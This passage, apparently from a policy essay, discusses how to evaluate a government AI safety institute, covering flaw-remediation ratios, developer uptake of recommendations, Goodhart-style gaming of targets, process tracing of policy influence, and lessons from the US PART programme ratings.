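*After Cheap Discovery* (2026), an article about software security, uses "remediation coverage" for the number of flaws fixed divided by the number identified. It argues that this ratio matters more now that flaws are easy to find. Unfixed flaws used to be undiscovered, but now the company often knows about them and has chosen to ship them.

The ratio can also be misleading when flaws become easier to find. If new tools raise the number of flaws found from 20 to 200, and the developer fixes 120 instead of 16, the share fixed falls from 80 to 60 per cent even though the developer is doing far more work. The sample criterion partly avoids this problem by counting only serious flaws. The institute should publish the number of unfixed flaws as well as the share fixed.

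Before the institute sends its findings, each developer gives the judge a sealed list of the safety changes it intends to make in the next 180 days, so the judge can see what the developer would have done anyway. The judge leaves out any recommendation that was already on the list. A log of known flaws is less informative, because a developer may know about a flaw for years without meaning to fix it.

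A friendly developer could distort this by submitting a short plan to make the institute look influential, and a hostile one could do so by listing every change it could think of. To catch padding, the judge can look at the planned changes on which the institute made no recommendation and count how many the developer carried out. If it carried out only five of 50, the plan didn't reflect what it really intended to do.

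The institute could run a randomised experiment on recommendations about minor flaws. Suppose it has 90 of them, sends 60 chosen at random to developers immediately, and holds back the other 30 for three months. If developers make 40 of the first group's changes in those three months (67 per cent) and six of the second group's (20 per cent), the advice raised the rate of change by about 47 percentage points. Holding back recommendations about serious flaws would be irresponsible, so the experiment would have to exclude them, and its result may not apply to them.

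### Gaming the target

The uptake criterion is the easiest of the four to game, since the institute writes the recommendations and can choose ones that developers will like. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, argued in the 1970s that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it is supposed to monitor. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, described a related problem in monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces his original claim that a pattern observed in the figures "will tend to collapse" once somebody uses it as a means of control. This can happen without anyone cheating. If easy fixes and safer models went together before the target existed, they may stop doing so once an institute concentrates on easy fixes.

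English ambulance services show both the damage and the benefits a target can bring. The government wanted them to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. From 2002 it included the target in public star ratings, and chief executives could lose their jobs over a bad rating. The number of services meeting the target rose from three in 2000–01 to 26 out of 31 in 2004–05. Inspectors then found that some services' recorded times had a spike at exactly eight minutes and a gap just after it, and that about a third of services had "corrected" times by hand. The services also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening, so the share of calls in that category varied fivefold.

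The improvement was mostly real, however. The inspectors estimated that the worst corrections added at most six percentage points, while performance had improved by up to 20. Wales had the same target without the public shaming and missed it, then missed two lower ones. But English services did not reach a larger share of less urgent calls within eight minutes, a measure for which they had no such target.

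*Improving public services*, a London School of Economics research summary, concludes that targets backed by sanctions can work if they accurately measure something important and are hard to manipulate. Where the target is only a proxy, as in policing, gaming can make performance worse. Uptake is a proxy, so nobody's job should depend on it alone. The judge should also use the inspectors' method and plot how long the fixes took. A cluster of fixes on day 179 would be suspicious, as would a batch of flaws the institute reclassified as "not serious" on day 181.

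Developers can game the criterion too, by blocking only the exact attack in the institute's report. In an American school experiment around 1970, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test results taught the children the answers to test questions. An outside evaluator uncovered it. Retests that reword the attack would show whether a developer had blocked only the original version.

### Influence on decisions

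Suppose the government decides in 2028 that AI developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the institute says this was its idea. There is only one government and one decision, so there is no comparison group. Evaluators have two methods for such cases.

Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed, builds a case for the claim and then tries to knock it down. For the reporting rule, it would go roughly as follows:

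1. State the question. Did the institute's advice change the rule, and in what respect?
2. Write out the chain of events that the claim implies, from memo to official to minister to rule. List the rival explanations, such as a similar law abroad, a newspaper scandal or pressure from a company.
3. Collect the evidence that already exists, including dated memos, drafts and minutes.
4. Write the story that best fits the evidence, and identify its weakest link.
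5. Look for new evidence on that link, for example by interviewing officials who opposed the rule.
6. Revise the story, give it to a critic, and reach a verdict.

Process tracing helps with the last three steps because it makes evaluators judge how strong each piece of evidence is. Evidence is strong if it would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others. A claim must pass a "hoop test" to survive, but passing proves little. Finding a "smoking gun" nearly proves the claim, but not finding one is much weaker evidence against it. The table starts from a 50 per cent chance that the advice mattered, and the other figures are invented.

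| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the advice mattered | Chance if it didn't | Verdict if found | Verdict if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test: an official opened the memo before the decision | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun: the draft changed from 30 days to 72 hours after the memo, using the memo's reasoning | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

The 89 per cent comes from 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05). If the panel finds both pieces of evidence, it shouldn't combine them as if they were independent. Nobody can copy a memo's reasoning without reading it, so the smoking gun already includes most of what the hoop test shows.

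In the sample criterion, "probably changed" would mean that the panel reaches at least 80 per cent. The panel should write down the chances in the middle columns before it opens the files, or it could adjust them to get the verdict it wanted. The method still relies on judgement, but a critic can dispute a particular number, such as the 5 per cent, without rejecting the whole verdict.

The institute might name ten decisions that were already likely to go the way it advised. Recording what officials planned before they received the advice would partly address this, and the minister's office could also choose half of the list. A deeper weakness is that an institute can be influential and wrong. An institute that scored well on influence but badly on foresight would be worse than one nobody listened to, so the two results should be reported together.

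### When AI changes faster than the criteria

A definition of "serious flaw" written in 2027 may be out of date by 2029. For example, it might cover only what a model tells people, when most of the danger by then comes from what agents do. The institute should be able to change the definition, as long as it keeps a dated copy of the old wording, as Anthropic does with its roadmap.

The institute should also score one year under both definitions. If its detection rate in 2028 was 72 per cent under the old definition and 58 per cent under the new one, 58 per cent becomes the baseline for later years. Readers can then see that the 14-point drop came from the new definition. Statistical offices do something similar when they change the basket of goods in a price index.

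The dated versions of the criteria need to be kept somewhere they will remain available if the institute's name or website changes. DSIT has committed to listing all its evaluations in the British government's Evaluation Registry, which would be a sensible place for the criteria too. The institute should change the criteria at most once a year. If a criterion becomes useless halfway through a year, the judge can say so beside the verdict.

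### Making sure someone uses the verdict

A set of criteria can have all seven parts and still change nothing. The largest test of this was the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART). OMB, the White House budget office, used it from 2002 to 2008 to grade nearly every federal programme and inform the president's budget proposals.

The Congressional Research Service's 2004 report for Congress, *The Bush Administration's Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART)*, explains how programmes were scored. OMB examiners and agency staff answered about 30 questions on each programme. Results counted for 50 per cent of the score, purpose and design for 20, management for 20, and planning for 10. Programmes scoring 85 or more were graded "effective", and those below 50 "ineffective". A programme without acceptable measures or data was generally graded "results not demonstrated" whatever its score, meaning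 that its effectiveness was unknown.

*Assessing Performance Budgeting at OMB* (Gilmour and Lewis, 2005) reports that 51 per cent of 234 programmes were graded "results not demonstrated" in the first year. It was also the most common grade for the 176 programmes that OMB added the next year, at 41 per cent. By January 2009, OMB and the agencies had assessed 1,017 programmes, and the share with that grade had fallen to 17 per cent. The White House's final list of them, *Results Not Demonstrated Programs*, still included the Department of Homeland Security's cyber security programme and a health department programme on biosurveillance.

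Some of the fall from 51 to 17 per cent was probably real improvement. But Heinrich (2011), in *How Credible Is the Evidence, and Does It Matter?*, also cites the possibilities that agencies became better at the paperwork or that OMB relaxed its standards. OMB could have checked whether it had relaxed its standards by having new examiners regrade 50 of the early programmes on the original evidence.

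Studies disagree about how the scores affected budgets, though none found a large effect. Gilmour and Lewis found that in the second year's budget, programmes with higher scores tended to get better proposals from the president, especially if they were small or medium-sized. The results section made up half of the score but mattered less than the section on purpose. *Does Performance Budgeting Work?* (Gilmour and Lewis, 2006), their study of the first year, found that higher scores went with larger proposed budgets only in departments traditionally associated with the Democrats. The Republican administration may have protected the programmes it liked and applied the scores to the rest.

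Congress made the final funding decisions. Heinrich examined 95 health programmes and found that their scores had no discernible effect on their funding up to 2008. Other researchers Heinrich cites found that better-rated programmes did somewhat better in Congress, but a study of nearly 7,000 congressional hearing reports found that members rarely used the ratings in budget decisions. Heinrich's result comes from a single department, so it doesn't rule out an effect in others.

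There are good reasons to link budgets only loosely to ratings. A bad result can mean that a programme is wasting money or that it has too little. Gilmour and Lewis point out that few people would cut the Border Patrol's budget because it fails to seal the border. PART may also have been more useful for improving programmes than for deciding their funding. GAO's *Performance Budgeting* (2004) found that more than 80 per cent of OMB's recommendations in the first year concerned design, assessment or management. GAO also warned that other decision-makers, including Congress, would probably not use the ratings unless they found them credible and agreed with the goals.

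An AI institute should therefore agree with the people who control its budget, such as a parliamentary committee, on its criteria and on what will follow a missed target, before the first measurement. After a miss, the judge should report the likely cause within 30 days, the minister should reply in writing within 60, and the committee should hold a hearing within 90. If the institute missed its detection target because developers gave it only three days with each model, it needs better access. If it had six weeks and still missed half of the flaws, it may need new methods or a new director. An automatic budget cut would be a mistake, because it would punish an institute for lacking staff and give it a strong reason to cheat.
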